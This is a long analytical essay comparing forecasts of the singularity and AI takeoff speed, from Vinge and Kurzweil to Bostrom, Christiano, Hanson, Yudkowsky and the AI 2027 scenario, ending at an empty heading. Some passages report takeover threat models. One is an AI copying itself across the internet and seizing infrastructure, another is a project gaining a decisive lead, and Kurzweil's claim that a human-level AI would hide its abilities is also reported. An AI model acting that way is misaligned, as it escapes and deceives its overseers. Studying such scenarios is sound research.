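Strong superhumanity is harder to describe, but Vinge expected such minds to communicate at widely varying rates, some far faster than speech or writing. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a single self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought this would undermine ordinary ideas of what a person is, and even of good and evil, because those ideas assume separate minds that exchange small amounts of information.

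The distinction exposes a gap in his argument. The evolutionary analogy is about running simulations faster, which alone gives only weak superhumanity. A society of people who think a million times faster than we do would be alarming, but we would know a good deal about what they wanted and feared. The strong form might put the future beyond our understanding, but Vinge supports that claim only with the dog example and some conjectures about networked minds. He concedes that it is hard to say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like.

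### The date, and signs that it isn't coming

In 1993, Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a friend, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. When asked later whether events were on schedule, Vinge (2010) kept the same range, which now has about four years left.

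Vinge's forecast relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, so it depended on how much hardware a mind requires. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could mean computers were ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubles every two years, closing the smaller gap takes about 20 years and closing the larger one takes about 66, which is well past 2030. Vinge also expected the software to take many false starts and to need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain.

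He also described what people should expect to see if no singularity was coming. Hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Machines would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up". People might experience this as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

Vinge's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) expanded this into a scenario called the Age of Failed Dreams, in which people never learn to write the necessary software. Large projects to exploit the new hardware fail ever more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise the failures. Customers then stop asking for better chips, manufacturers slow their plans, and Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. Storage and other simple, regular hardware would be the last to stagnate.

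This part of Vinge's work is useful because it gives us something to check. The predicted levelling-off did not arrive in the early 2000s. The transistor counts that Thorstad cites were still climbing in 2022, although each doubling took far more research than before. That is evidence against the Age of Failed Dreams on Vinge's timetable, but better hardware was only a precondition for his singularity.

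In 2007, Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. If it didn't happen, he thought a cycle of disasters and recoveries was much more plausible than a lasting golden age, and he also feared a return to nuclear confrontation.

### Does a smarter mind make the future unpredictable?

Vinge made both stronger and weaker claims about how much we can know about what follows the singularity. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In the 2007 talk, he compared us to a flatworm trying to imagine opera, and said this makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition.

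Chess shows why this is only partly right. A beginner playing a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could always do so could play just as well. But the beginner can predict with great confidence that the grandmaster will win, and the prediction becomes safer as the gap in skill grows. So someone who can't predict a smarter mind's actions may still be able to predict their result.

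This works because both players know what the grandmaster is trying to do. With a superhuman mind, we would need some idea of its goals and whether it faced rivals of similar ability. If we knew neither, we could infer from its intelligence only that it would probably get whatever it wanted. We could still rule some things out, because even a superhuman mind can't break the laws of physics.

Even a correct forecast of the result may leave out what matters to us. The beginner knows who will win but can't say which pieces will be left on the board. If people's lives are a side effect of what a superhuman mind is doing, we can know that it will succeed and still know little about what happens to them. Vinge's claim is much more persuasive when applied to such details than when applied to everything.

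Kurzweil replies that human powers of abstraction are good enough for us to say meaningful things about life after the singularity, even though the brain is limited to about a hundred trillion connections. He says he found it difficult to look past the arrival of superhuman machines when he wrote his first book in the 1980s, but changed his mind after thinking about it for about twenty years. His reply is a fair answer to the flatworm comparison, because people, unlike flatworms, have theories of computation, economics and minds. Abstraction lets us form sensible hypotheses, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular one is right. Kurzweil's own forecast, in which superhuman intelligences appear to ordinary people as their devoted servants, needs much more support than that.

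He also expects people to merge with their technology and become much smarter, so their ability to understand would grow along with what they had to understand. That might help people living through the change, but it can't help anyone who has to forecast it beforehand.

Hanson (1998) tried to clarify Vinge's claim in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, inviting 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open debate followed by email. In a message that Hanson forwarded during the debate, Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of another few years of technical progress, and once it exists, progress will be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. Hanson found it hard to object to this wording and accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", but he was disappointed with how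 little of the claim was left. In a later message, which Lorrey (1998) quotes, he complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

The weaker claim is easier to believe and fits the rest of Vinge's 1993 essay better. He compares people to someone about to start an avalanche who can choose the starting conditions and perhaps make the outcome less hostile, though he admits that the right nudge may not be clear. Trying to choose those conditions would be pointless if nobody could foresee anything beyond the singularity.

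## Does Ray Kurzweil's singularity need an intelligence explosion?

Kurzweil's singularity can begin without an intelligence explosion. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, a definition that does not require machines to design machines. Kurzweil sees this period as the near-vertical stretch of a trend that started long before there were computers or people. Like Good, he expects machines to improve their own designs, but he sees this as a later stage of the same trend. He bases his date of 2045 on the price of computing and the amount people spend on it.

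### The law of accelerating returns

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil presents the law of accelerating returns as a general claim about evolution. Each stage produces the methods used to create the next, so progress speeds up. When a process becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, and this second feedback makes the growth rate itself rise.

Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he applies the same law to both. The first cells took billions of years to develop, the animal body plans of the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. People then took tens of thousands of years to develop sharp tools, fire and the wheel, but the World Wide Web went from invention to mass use in about a decade.

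A paradigm, in Kurzweil's sense, is a method of solving a problem. It produces exponential growth until its potential runs out, and then another method replaces it. Computing has gone through five: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth, which Kurzweil expected to give way to three-dimensional molecular computing, with Moore's law ending by 2019. Four successful replacements are some evidence that a fifth will follow, but they don't guarantee it, and Kurzweil accepts that a forecaster has to check whether a new method is available.

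He also estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years. If the first decade of this century runs at twice the rate of the year 2000, it yields 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate. The second decade yields 40 years and the tenth yields 10,240, for a total of about 20,000 years over the century. A "year of progress" is a doubtful unit, though, because Kurzweil measures progress by how often one paradigm replaces another, and people can disagree about what counts as a paradigm.

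### From knowledge to computers and back

The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), turns the law into equations. It uses V for the computing speed that a given sum buys, W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t for time. The first derivation has three steps:

1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
2. Knowledge grows in proportion to computing power: dW/dt = c₂V.
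3. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t).

This growth is exponential because doubling the knowledge also doubles the new knowledge added each year. Kurzweil considers the first step conservative because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. For example, a circuit that runs twice as fast and an algorithm that needs half as many steps together make a machine four times as fast.

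The second derivation adds N, the resources people devote to computing:

1. Resources grow exponentially: N = c₃e^(c₄t).
2. Knowledge now grows in proportion to both resources and computing power: dW/dt = c₂NV.
3. This gives dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W, so W = W₀exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)).

The result is double exponential growth, and all of the acceleration comes from rising spending. If spending stopped rising, growth would be exponential again.

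Kurzweil fits a curve of this kind to twentieth-century machines. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is 10 to the power of 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11. Working through the formula gives these values:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 0.00006 | 3.6 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
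| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8 months |

Kurzweil assumes that 10^16 calculations per second are enough to reproduce what a human brain does, so he gives 2023 as the year when $1,000 would buy that much computing power.

The curve does not fit the derivation well. It has the same form as the double exponential solution, with c₄, the growth rate of resources in the derivation, equal to about 1.2% a year. But Kurzweil expects annual spending on computation to rise from about $100 billion in 2005 to $1 trillion by 2030, which is more than 9% a year. If knowledge grew in proportion to spending, it would grow ten times as fast by 2030, and computing power would double about every six weeks, rather than every ten months as on his curve. So on his own figures, extra money speeds up progress much less than the equation implies, which agrees with Thorstad's argument that ideas get harder to find.

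### Why Kurzweil rejects infinite growth

The appendix also considers stronger feedback, in which dW/dt = W^a. If a is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic. The solution has the form W₀/(T − t)^(1/(a − 1)), which reaches infinity at date T, and a higher a brings that date closer. If W starts at 1, it reaches infinity after 1 unit of time when a is 2, which is Bostrom's explosive case, after 10 units when a is 1.1, and after 100 when a is 1.01.

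Kurzweil rejects hyperbolic growth for two reasons. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and he thinks the trends so far match a double exponential. But finite matter and energy would also stop exponential and double exponential growth. All three formulas eventually fail, so they should be compared by how well they describe growth before then. The second reason depends on a few shrinking doubling times, which a hyperbola could also fit.

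He prefers a milder kind of feedback that he compares to the value of a network. Robert Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet, proposed that a network's value rises with the square of the number of users. Kurzweil thinks this is too generous, because the Internet becomes more useful to him when it doubles in size, but not twice as useful. He therefore puts the value of a network with n users at n × log(n). Applied to knowledge, this gives dW/dt = W + W ln W, and the result is again a double exponential. (The solution he prints is exp(e^t). The exact one, starting from W = 1, is exp(e^t − 1), which differs only by a constant factor.)

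But Kurzweil's first route to double exponential growth avoids infinity only because its equations make resources depend on the date. When he describes his law in words, he makes resources depend on results, because people invest more in computing as it becomes more effective. If resources rose in proportion to W, then dW/dt would be proportional to W², and W would reach infinity at a finite date. For growth to remain double exponential, something has to cancel this extra feedback. Diminishing returns could do so, but Kurzweil's equations leave them out, so the equations cannot show why the feedback he describes would not lead to an explosion.

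Kurzweil's curve has no infinite point, so his singularity has no exact moment. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he agrees that it is not a discrete event and compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside. He thinks people can still reason about what lies beyond it, which is his main disagreement with Vinge. He later moved a little closer to Vinge's view, writing in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that we can't say with confidence what life will be like afterwards.

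### How far does Kurzweil accept Good's loop?

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil quotes Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine and briefly discusses "runaway AI", his term for machines designing better machines in rounds that each take less time than the last. He calls the logic valid and objects only to the idea that the runaway would start as soon as a machine reached the human level.

Kurzweil argues that ordinary human intelligence isn't enough to improve intelligence. He imagines giving the task to a hundred people from a shopping mall. They would make little progress, even with the design of a human mind in front of them, and faster thinking and better memories would not immediately help. But a hundred scientists and engineers with the right training could improve the design. If a machine matched a hundred such people, then a thousand, then a million, all working much faster than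 humans do, progress would accelerate rapidly.

Kurzweil therefore gives separate dates for human-level AI and the singularity. He expects a machine to pass the Turing test around 2029, meaning that judges who exchange written messages with it won't be able to tell it from a person. In 2005 he considered this roughly equivalent to matching an average educated adult. Machines would spend the 2030s acquiring the skills and knowledge they still lacked, and the extraordinary expansion would come in the mid-2040s. Sixteen years from human-level AI to the singularity is a slow takeoff compared with the hours that Vinge once thought possible.

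Good's feedback starts when a machine becomes a better designer than people are, but Kurzweil's has no such starting point. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the universe. Each epoch uses the results of the one before, and the singularity begins with the fifth. When machines reach the human level, they take over more of the work that people and their tools were already doing. Kurzweil says that machine intelligence will then soar past ours and continue its "double-exponential ascent", so the same growth curve applies before and after machines reach the human level.

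Kurzweil also expects people to remain part of the process. In the 2001 essay, he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, because most of their thinking happens outside their biological brains. They would find ways to become more intelligent still. Once they worked a million times faster than people do now, an hour would bring a century of progress. This is very close to Good's loop, except that enhanced people do the designing. Kurzweil expects human and machine intelligence to merge, rather than machines leaving human intelligence far behind as Good expected.

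Kurzweil's forecast depends heavily on the merger of humans and machines. J. Storrs Hall, in The Futurist's *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), complained that Kurzweil "finesses" the problem of runaway AI by assuming that people will model machine minds on human brains, with human values already inside them. Hall agreed that this would be prudent but thought someone would probably find a shortcut. He also expected AI built by other methods to arrive well before anyone could scan a brain neuron by neuron, and he has been right about that. Kurzweil had predicted that robots the size of blood cells would scan brains from the inside during the 2020s, but the language models he now cites as evidence of progress learned from text rather than from brain scans.

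Kurzweil's explanation for the delay after 2029 has also become weaker. In his 2024 book, he says that an AI system able to pass the Turing test will far exceed the best humans in most fields and will have to hide some of its abilities to seem human. His comparison with a hundred people from a shopping mall no longer fits such a system. If it could also do AI research at that level, Good's loop could begin around 2029. Kurzweil does expect self-improving AI in the 2030s, but he still puts the singularity at 2045 because he now ties that date to the time needed to extend human brains by connecting them to computers.

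If Good's loop never led to runaway improvement, the early part of Kurzweil's trend would still hold, because computing became cheaper throughout the twentieth century with people designing the computers. The later part would be harder to defend, because he expects engineers with vastly enhanced minds to work out each further improvement as computers approach their physical limits. His forecast therefore needs some recursive self-improvement to keep the trend going, but that self-improvement does not have to start suddenly or produce growth without limit.

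### Where 2045 comes from

Kurzweil compares the computing power people produce each year with that of all human brains. Ten billion brains at 10^16 calculations per second make 10^26. In the early 2030s, he expects $1,000 to buy at least 10^17 calculations per second. At $1 trillion of spending a year, people would then be adding at least 10^26 a year, roughly the capacity of the whole human race. He does not call this the singularity because it would not expand our intelligence enough. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26, so one year's production would equal a billion human races. That is his reason for choosing 2045. (The fitted curve in the appendix actually reaches 10^26 in 2049.)

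AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds the threshold hard to justify. A billion human races' worth of computing might make sense as an upper limit, by which point something disruptive should already have happened, but it is unclear why adding one human race's worth every year would leave society largely intact. Kurzweil's date also assumes that the software will be ready in time. His evidence is that brain scanner resolution and brain database size were doubling every year, with working models of the brain following close behind. AI Impacts replies that he never compares the growth of understanding with the growth of hardware in years, so we cannot tell whether the software would arrive on schedule.

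The hardware forecast is easier to check. According to Kurzweil, a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. His 2005 curve implied a gain of about 220,000 times by 2023, which is about 20 times as large. If the curve started at the right level in 2005, $1,000 will buy the computing power of a brain around 2029, six years later than he forecast.

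More important for his theory, the doubling time has stopped shrinking. In 2001 and again in 2005, Kurzweil said that computing power per dollar was doubling every year and that the pace was increasing. His 2024 figure for the doubling time is about sixteen months. He now describes the record since 1939 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is ordinary exponential growth. The second level of growth, which he set out to explain in his appendix, no longer appears in his figures.

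If computing power per dollar keeps doubling at the slower rate of once every sixteen months, $1,000 will not buy 10^26 calculations per second until around 2073. Kurzweil still dates the singularity to 2045, but he has reduced the increase in intelligence he expects by then. In 2005 he predicted that human intelligence would multiply by billions, whereas in 2024 he says that we will extend our minds "many millions-fold", about a thousand times less. Even that looks ambitious on the hardware trend alone, since $1,000 would buy the equivalent of only about 5,000 brains in 2045.

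His forecast for human-level AI has done better. In 1999, he first gave 2029 as the date when a machine would pass the Turing test, which many observers then thought would never happen. He has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules stricter than most. In a 2018 survey, AI experts still expected human-level machine intelligence only around 2060. By May 2022, the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus had reached 2029. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecasts were August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI system and October 2032 for the first general one. Kurzweil's date is no longer extreme, though agreement with other forecasts can't show that it is right.

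Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to reach full molecular manufacturing, in which machines assemble almost any product molecule by molecule, around 2025, a few years before human-level AI. It has not arrived, and he now expects nanotechnology to mature in the 2030s. His predictions about AI have held up better than his reasons for them, which relied on hardware becoming cheaper than it has and on brain scans that nobody has made.

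### Chosen milestones

Kurzweil's claim that acceleration has continued throughout history depends on which events he counts. He plots major events on logarithmic scales by how long ago they happened and how much time passed before the next one. The points lie close to a straight line. An obvious objection is that he chose events that would produce that line.

Kurzweil replies with fifteen lists of key events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, which show the same acceleration. The physicist Theodore Modis also grouped events from thirteen lists into 28 clusters and found the same pattern. This is a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil picked the events himself. It is less convincing against a bias that all the list-makers share, because combining lists cancels out only individual quirks. People know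 far more about the last century than about the age of the first cells, so they tend to record recent changes in finer detail.

On Kurzweil's chart, life began roughly four billion years ago, and the next event came two billion years later. The personal computer appeared about thirty years before his book, and the World Wide Web followed fourteen years later. In both cases, the next event came about halfway between the previous one and the time of the book. If every gap were half of the time remaining, the rate of events would grow hyperbolically and become infinite on the day Kurzweil drew the chart, and anyone who redrew the chart later would get a later date.

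The writer Kevin Drum extended the line towards the present, and Kevin Kelly, the founder of *Wired*, used his version in the essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". Kurzweil answered that nobody can validly extend a line on this kind of chart, because a forecaster needs an ordinary time scale and the chart shows only that change has accelerated. He is right about the mathematics, but then the chart can't support any particular date, or even the claim that growth has been double exponential.

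Kelly's main objection was that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere. From any point on it, the past looks flat and the future steep, so the singularity always seems near. Kurzweil agrees that the curve has no special point, but says that its effects change as it rises. When the early Internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists were interested. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, which was the same eightfold growth but had far greater consequences. This is a fair reply, but it also means that we can't use the shape of the curve to predict when the singularity will come. Kurzweil has to show separately how much computing would transform society, and setting a billionfold threshold doesn't show that.

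In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus argued that a singularity depends crucially on whether information can replace other inputs, such as labour and raw materials. If it can't, those inputs will limit growth, and cheaper computing will raise it only modestly. If it can, productivity growth should speed up and capital should receive a growing share of national income. Taken together, his tests of economic data suggested that the singularity is not near.

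Kurzweil generally answers cautious forecasts by saying that people miss the acceleration because a short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. This is a weak defence against Nordhaus, who was testing whether growth rates were rising, as they would under double exponential growth. A better defence is that computing may still have been too small a part of the economy for the effect to show. But Kurzweil would then need to say when the effect should appear in the productivity figures, which a date for computing power alone does not establish.

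## What makes a takeoff fast, and how is its speed measured?

Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and his singularity, while Vinge once thought that hours might be enough. To compare these forecasts, we need to know where each period starts and ends and what is expected to change in between. Bostrom, Christiano and Davidson each chose different thresholds, so the same events can count as a fast takeoff under one definition and a slow one under another.

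### Three clocks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom measures a takeoff from when a machine matches a typical adult in every area to when it reaches superintelligence. A takeoff is fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Its length depends on the two quantities in his growth equation, design effort and recalcitrance (resistance to improvement).

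Bostrom expects design effort to rise twice, first when a system begins to look promising and investors and researchers do more, and again after what he calls the crossover, when most of the system's further improvement comes from its own work. Rising design effort can make a takeoff much faster. Suppose a system starts at level 1, improving by 1 unit a month, and has to reach level 100. If recalcitrance stays constant, the system needs 99 months with constant design effort, but under five months if design effort grows in proportion to its level.

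Bostrom's thresholds are natural but hard to observe. A system might prove theorems better than any mathematician yet be unable to run a small shop, and people could argue for years about whether the takeoff had begun.

Christiano's 2018 post avoids this problem by looking at economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at the roughly 3% a year of recent decades it takes about 23 years. Christiano chose this test because he wanted to know what the world will be like when extremely powerful AI arrives. If the takeoff is slow, weaker AI will already have transformed the world by then, and governments and companies will have had some years to react.

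This test has the advantage of using figures that statistical offices already publish. But output also depends on how soon people put AI to use, and the test can identify a fast takeoff only after output has doubled within a year, which may be too late to help.

Davidson's 2023 report measures takeoff by what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ends when AI could automate all of them. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that his model assumes AI improves continuously as developers add training compute and find better algorithms. The length of a takeoff depends on how much more effective compute the later system needs than the earlier one, and how quickly developers can supply it.

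Suppose the later system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the earlier one. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the takeoff lasts four years. If AI's help with research raises that growth to a hundredfold a year after two years, the takeoff lasts three. Self-improvement shortens the takeoff in this example, but the size of the gap between the two systems matters just as much, and nobody can measure it in advance.

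### One invented history

The table shows two versions of world output for an imaginary takeoff, with the same AI milestone dates in both. In the first, businesses adopt AI as soon as it is useful. In the second, licensing rules, lawsuits and a shortage of electricity keep most AI out of the economy until 2036.

| Date | What AI can do | Output with early use | Output with delayed use |
|---|---|---|---|
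| January 2030 | | 100 | 100 |
| January 2031 | 20% of cognitive tasks | 105 | 103 |
| January 2032 | | 115 | 106 |
| January 2033 | | 135 | 109 |
| January 2034 | | 170 | 113 |
| July 2034 | Matches a typical adult | | |
| January 2035 | All cognitive tasks | 225 | 117 |
| September 2035 | Superintelligence | | |
| January 2036 | | 330 | 122 |
| January 2037 | | 680 | 260 |

The takeoff lasts 14 months by Bostrom's measure, from July 2034 to September 2035, which makes it moderate. It lasts four years by Davidson's, from January 2031 to January 2035. Neither result depends on which output column we use.

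By Christiano's measure, identical machines can produce a slow or a fast takeoff, depending on how early they are used. With early use, output rises from 105 to 225 in the four years to January 2035 and doesn't double within a single year until 2036, so the takeoff is slow. With delayed use, output grows by 15% in the four years before January 2036 and then more than doubles in one year, so the takeoff is fast.

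The measures can also conflict in the other direction. If superintelligence had arrived within a week of July 2034, Bostrom would have called the takeoff fast. But if builders couldn't put up factories and power stations any faster than before, output might still have followed the early-use column, and the takeoff would have been slow by Christiano's test.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

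Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog to which both contributed, was about speed and about whether a single project could pull so far ahead of the rest of the world that it could do as it liked. People often remember only the dispute about speed. Hanson expected very rapid growth but was much more sceptical that one project would pull ahead.

Hanson bases his argument about speed on past growth. He estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, the farming economy doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years. Farming therefore multiplied the growth rate by nearly 280, and industry multiplied it by 60. If another such change multiplied it by an amount in the same range, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. He also noted that each of these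 changes took less time than the older economy took to double. If the next one followed that pattern, it would take less than 15 years.

He thinks the most likely cause is a machine that can do people's work and is cheap to copy. The workforce could then grow as fast as factories could build computers, even if no machine designed a better one.

Two transitions are very few to generalise from, and the estimates for prehistory are rough. We also can't predict from the pattern when another transition will happen, or whether one will. But large and lasting rises in the growth rate have happened before, which weakens the objection that steady growth over the past century rules out another.

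Hanson drew on the same history when he argued against the idea that one AI developer would get far ahead of the rest. Farming and industry both began in particular places, but neighbours copied the new methods, traded with the places that used them and hired people who knew how they worked. Britain industrialised first and gained a great deal, but some other countries later caught up. Hanson expected AI developers to borrow from each other in the same way.

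Hanson also doubted that a small team could find an advantage large enough to matter. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), a Center on Long-Term Risk essay that favours a gradual takeoff, cites his experience as an AI researcher. In nine years, he never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another, and he thought that getting many details right mattered more. He argued that to be much better at learning in general, a project would have to be much better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning. Anders Sandberg, whom the essay also quotes, adds that a project covering so many specialities needs many specialists, so it can't remain small.

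Yudkowsky replied that the earlier transitions did not change the human brain, so they are poor guides to a change in intelligence itself. He also expected AI projects to share less than farmers or manufacturers did. A component from one AI system might be useless in another with a different design, and a project well ahead would have good reasons to keep its methods secret. His main argument for a runaway leader, though, was that a project that started a self-sustaining loop of improvement even slightly before the others could extend its lead faster than they could catch up.

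When one project is a month behind another on the same path, the leader is only 6% more capable if capability doubles every year, but about twenty times as capable if it doubles every week. A lead that matters little at ordinary rates of progress could therefore be decisive in a very fast takeoff, provided that the follower can't copy the leader's work.

That proviso is important because lead time matters much less if a rival can steal the leader's work. Christiano warns that China could steal a finished system. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training one, and maybe the finished system too. Theft would also narrow the gap, though it is a much less friendly way to spread technology than the trade and imitation Hanson had in mind.

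The Center on Long-Term Risk essay also cites an argument by J. Storrs Hall, who compared a self-improving machine with the whole world economy. To take over by its own efforts, the machine would have to outpace seven billion people and all their factories and raw materials. It would do better to specialise, sell its services and buy what it needed, as most people do. This is a good reason to doubt that one machine would build everything itself. It is a weaker reason to expect humans to stay in control, because, according to the essay, even a human-level system could copy itself across the internet and perhaps seize important infrastructure without rapid self-improvement.

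The essay suggests that the length of the takeoff may matter less than who controls the resulting AI. Anyone hoping to influence events should concentrate on the developers if a handful of them will control it, but laws and public institutions matter more if AI spreads widely. Power could still become concentrated in a slow takeoff, because a ruler could program machine servants to obey and would have less reason to fear a rebellion.

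### Takeoff without self-improvement

A takeoff can be fast by Bostrom's measure even if no machine contributes to AI research. One cause is what he calls a hardware overhang, a stock of chips already large enough to run human-level AI at enormous scale once someone writes the software.

When a developer finishes training a large model, the chips that trained it are free to run it. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as generating one. Suppose a model is trained on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days. The same chips could then generate about 60 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 600 billion a day. If a researcher's thinking and writing come to 100,000 tokens a day, that equals the output of six million researchers. In practice, chips run less efficiently when generating text than when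 training, but even a tenfold loss would leave the equivalent of 600,000 researchers.

If this model were the first to do a researcher's job properly, the research workforce would multiply within days of the end of training. But if the developer was already running a slightly weaker model on other chips, the developer gains only the difference between the two, and much of the jump has happened earlier, in smaller steps. Large numbers of copies therefore cause a sudden takeoff only if the previous model was close to useless for research.

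An overhang also requires chips that were idle or used for something much less valuable. That seems unlikely while AI companies are competing for every chip they can get, but a single large insight could still create an overhang. If a new method ran human-level AI on a thousandth of the computing power, a stock of chips that had been too small could suddenly do a thousand times as much of this work.

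Bostrom also considers the case where a system lacks only one idea, and finding it takes the system from well below human level to well above it. Hanson's experience counts against this. So does the common view among data scientists, repeated in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, that more data usually helps more than a cleverer algorithm.

The best-known evidence for a jump comes from human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet people have gone to the Moon, so a modest change seems to have had an enormous effect. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for technological ability, which appeared late, so nothing had pushed earlier apes to make the most of what they had. AI developers, by contrast, deliberately look for useful abilities and will sell a half-finished version as soon as it is worth buying. His argument seems right for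 abilities that are useful in part, but weaker for an ability that does nothing until it is complete.

### Why a slow takeoff may come sooner

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how capable AI will be before superintelligence. Christiano expects more capable AI at every stage before then than Yudkowsky does. Because that AI would help with research, a smooth takeoff may come sooner than an abrupt one.

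Suppose superintelligence is 20 years of research away if people work without AI. In a smooth takeoff, useful AI arrives early, and the pace of research doubles each time researchers complete a quarter of the work. The four quarters take 5 years, 2.5 years, 15 months and seven and a half months, for a total of 9.4 years. In an abrupt takeoff, AI gives no help for 19 years, then does the last year's worth of work in a week. The final stretch is much faster in the abrupt takeoff, but superintelligence arrives almost ten years earlier in the smooth one, and people see it coming for longer.

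This example assumes that partial AI greatly speeds up research. If it were mostly a distraction, the smooth path would no longer be ahead early on.

Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any past growth in world output, which has never doubled in four years. China's economy doubled about every seven years during its long boom, one of the fastest in history. If world output doubled in four years, then in two, then in one, it would be eight times as large after seven years. At 3% annual growth, that increase would take about 70 years.

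Yudkowsky doubts that output will give this kind of warning. He thinks regulation and slow-moving institutions could keep AI out of large parts of the economy until it is powerful enough to act without anyone's permission, which is roughly the delayed-use column in the table. If he is right, steady output growth would be weak evidence that AI isn't advancing, though his objection doesn't show that AI itself will advance suddenly.

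### The takeoff in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published account of a fast takeoff. It is a period-by-period scenario with two endings, based on trends, war games, expert feedback and Daniel Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding work early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI, which is a higher bar than full automation of coding, so by his measure this takeoff would last less than a year and still count only as moderate.

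The year in the title of *AI 2027* is the one its authors called the single most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not, were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, says that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. The post suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case, meaning only about one future in five would move faster.

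Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade their AI 2027 scenario because it contains so many dated numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares each quantitative forecast with what happened and calculates a pace, where 100% means events are keeping up with the scenario. The overall estimate was about 65%. Other ways of averaging gave 58% to 84%, depending mostly on whether they counted individual predictions or grouped them by subject. They found most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. In July 2026 they raised the overall estimate to about 75%.

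If events continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. Both estimates assume a constant pace. When Lifland and Kokotajlo published the grade, they expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow, which would make the dates later unless AI's own contribution made up for it.

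The 65% average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. An article on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the *AI 2027* team's own estimate, AI's speedup of AI research had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. That figure matters most because the scenario's takeoff depends on AI speeding up research. A reply from the *AI 2027* side said that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. The criticism stands, because high revenue is good evidence that AI is useful but doesn't show that it is speeding up research.

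*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published that December, had already put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI was doubling the speed of coding. The estimate was very uncertain, since his evidence ranged from a study that found a speed-up of 4% to 20%, probably an underestimate, to an Anthropic staff survey that averaged a factor of four.

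### The forecasts of November 2026

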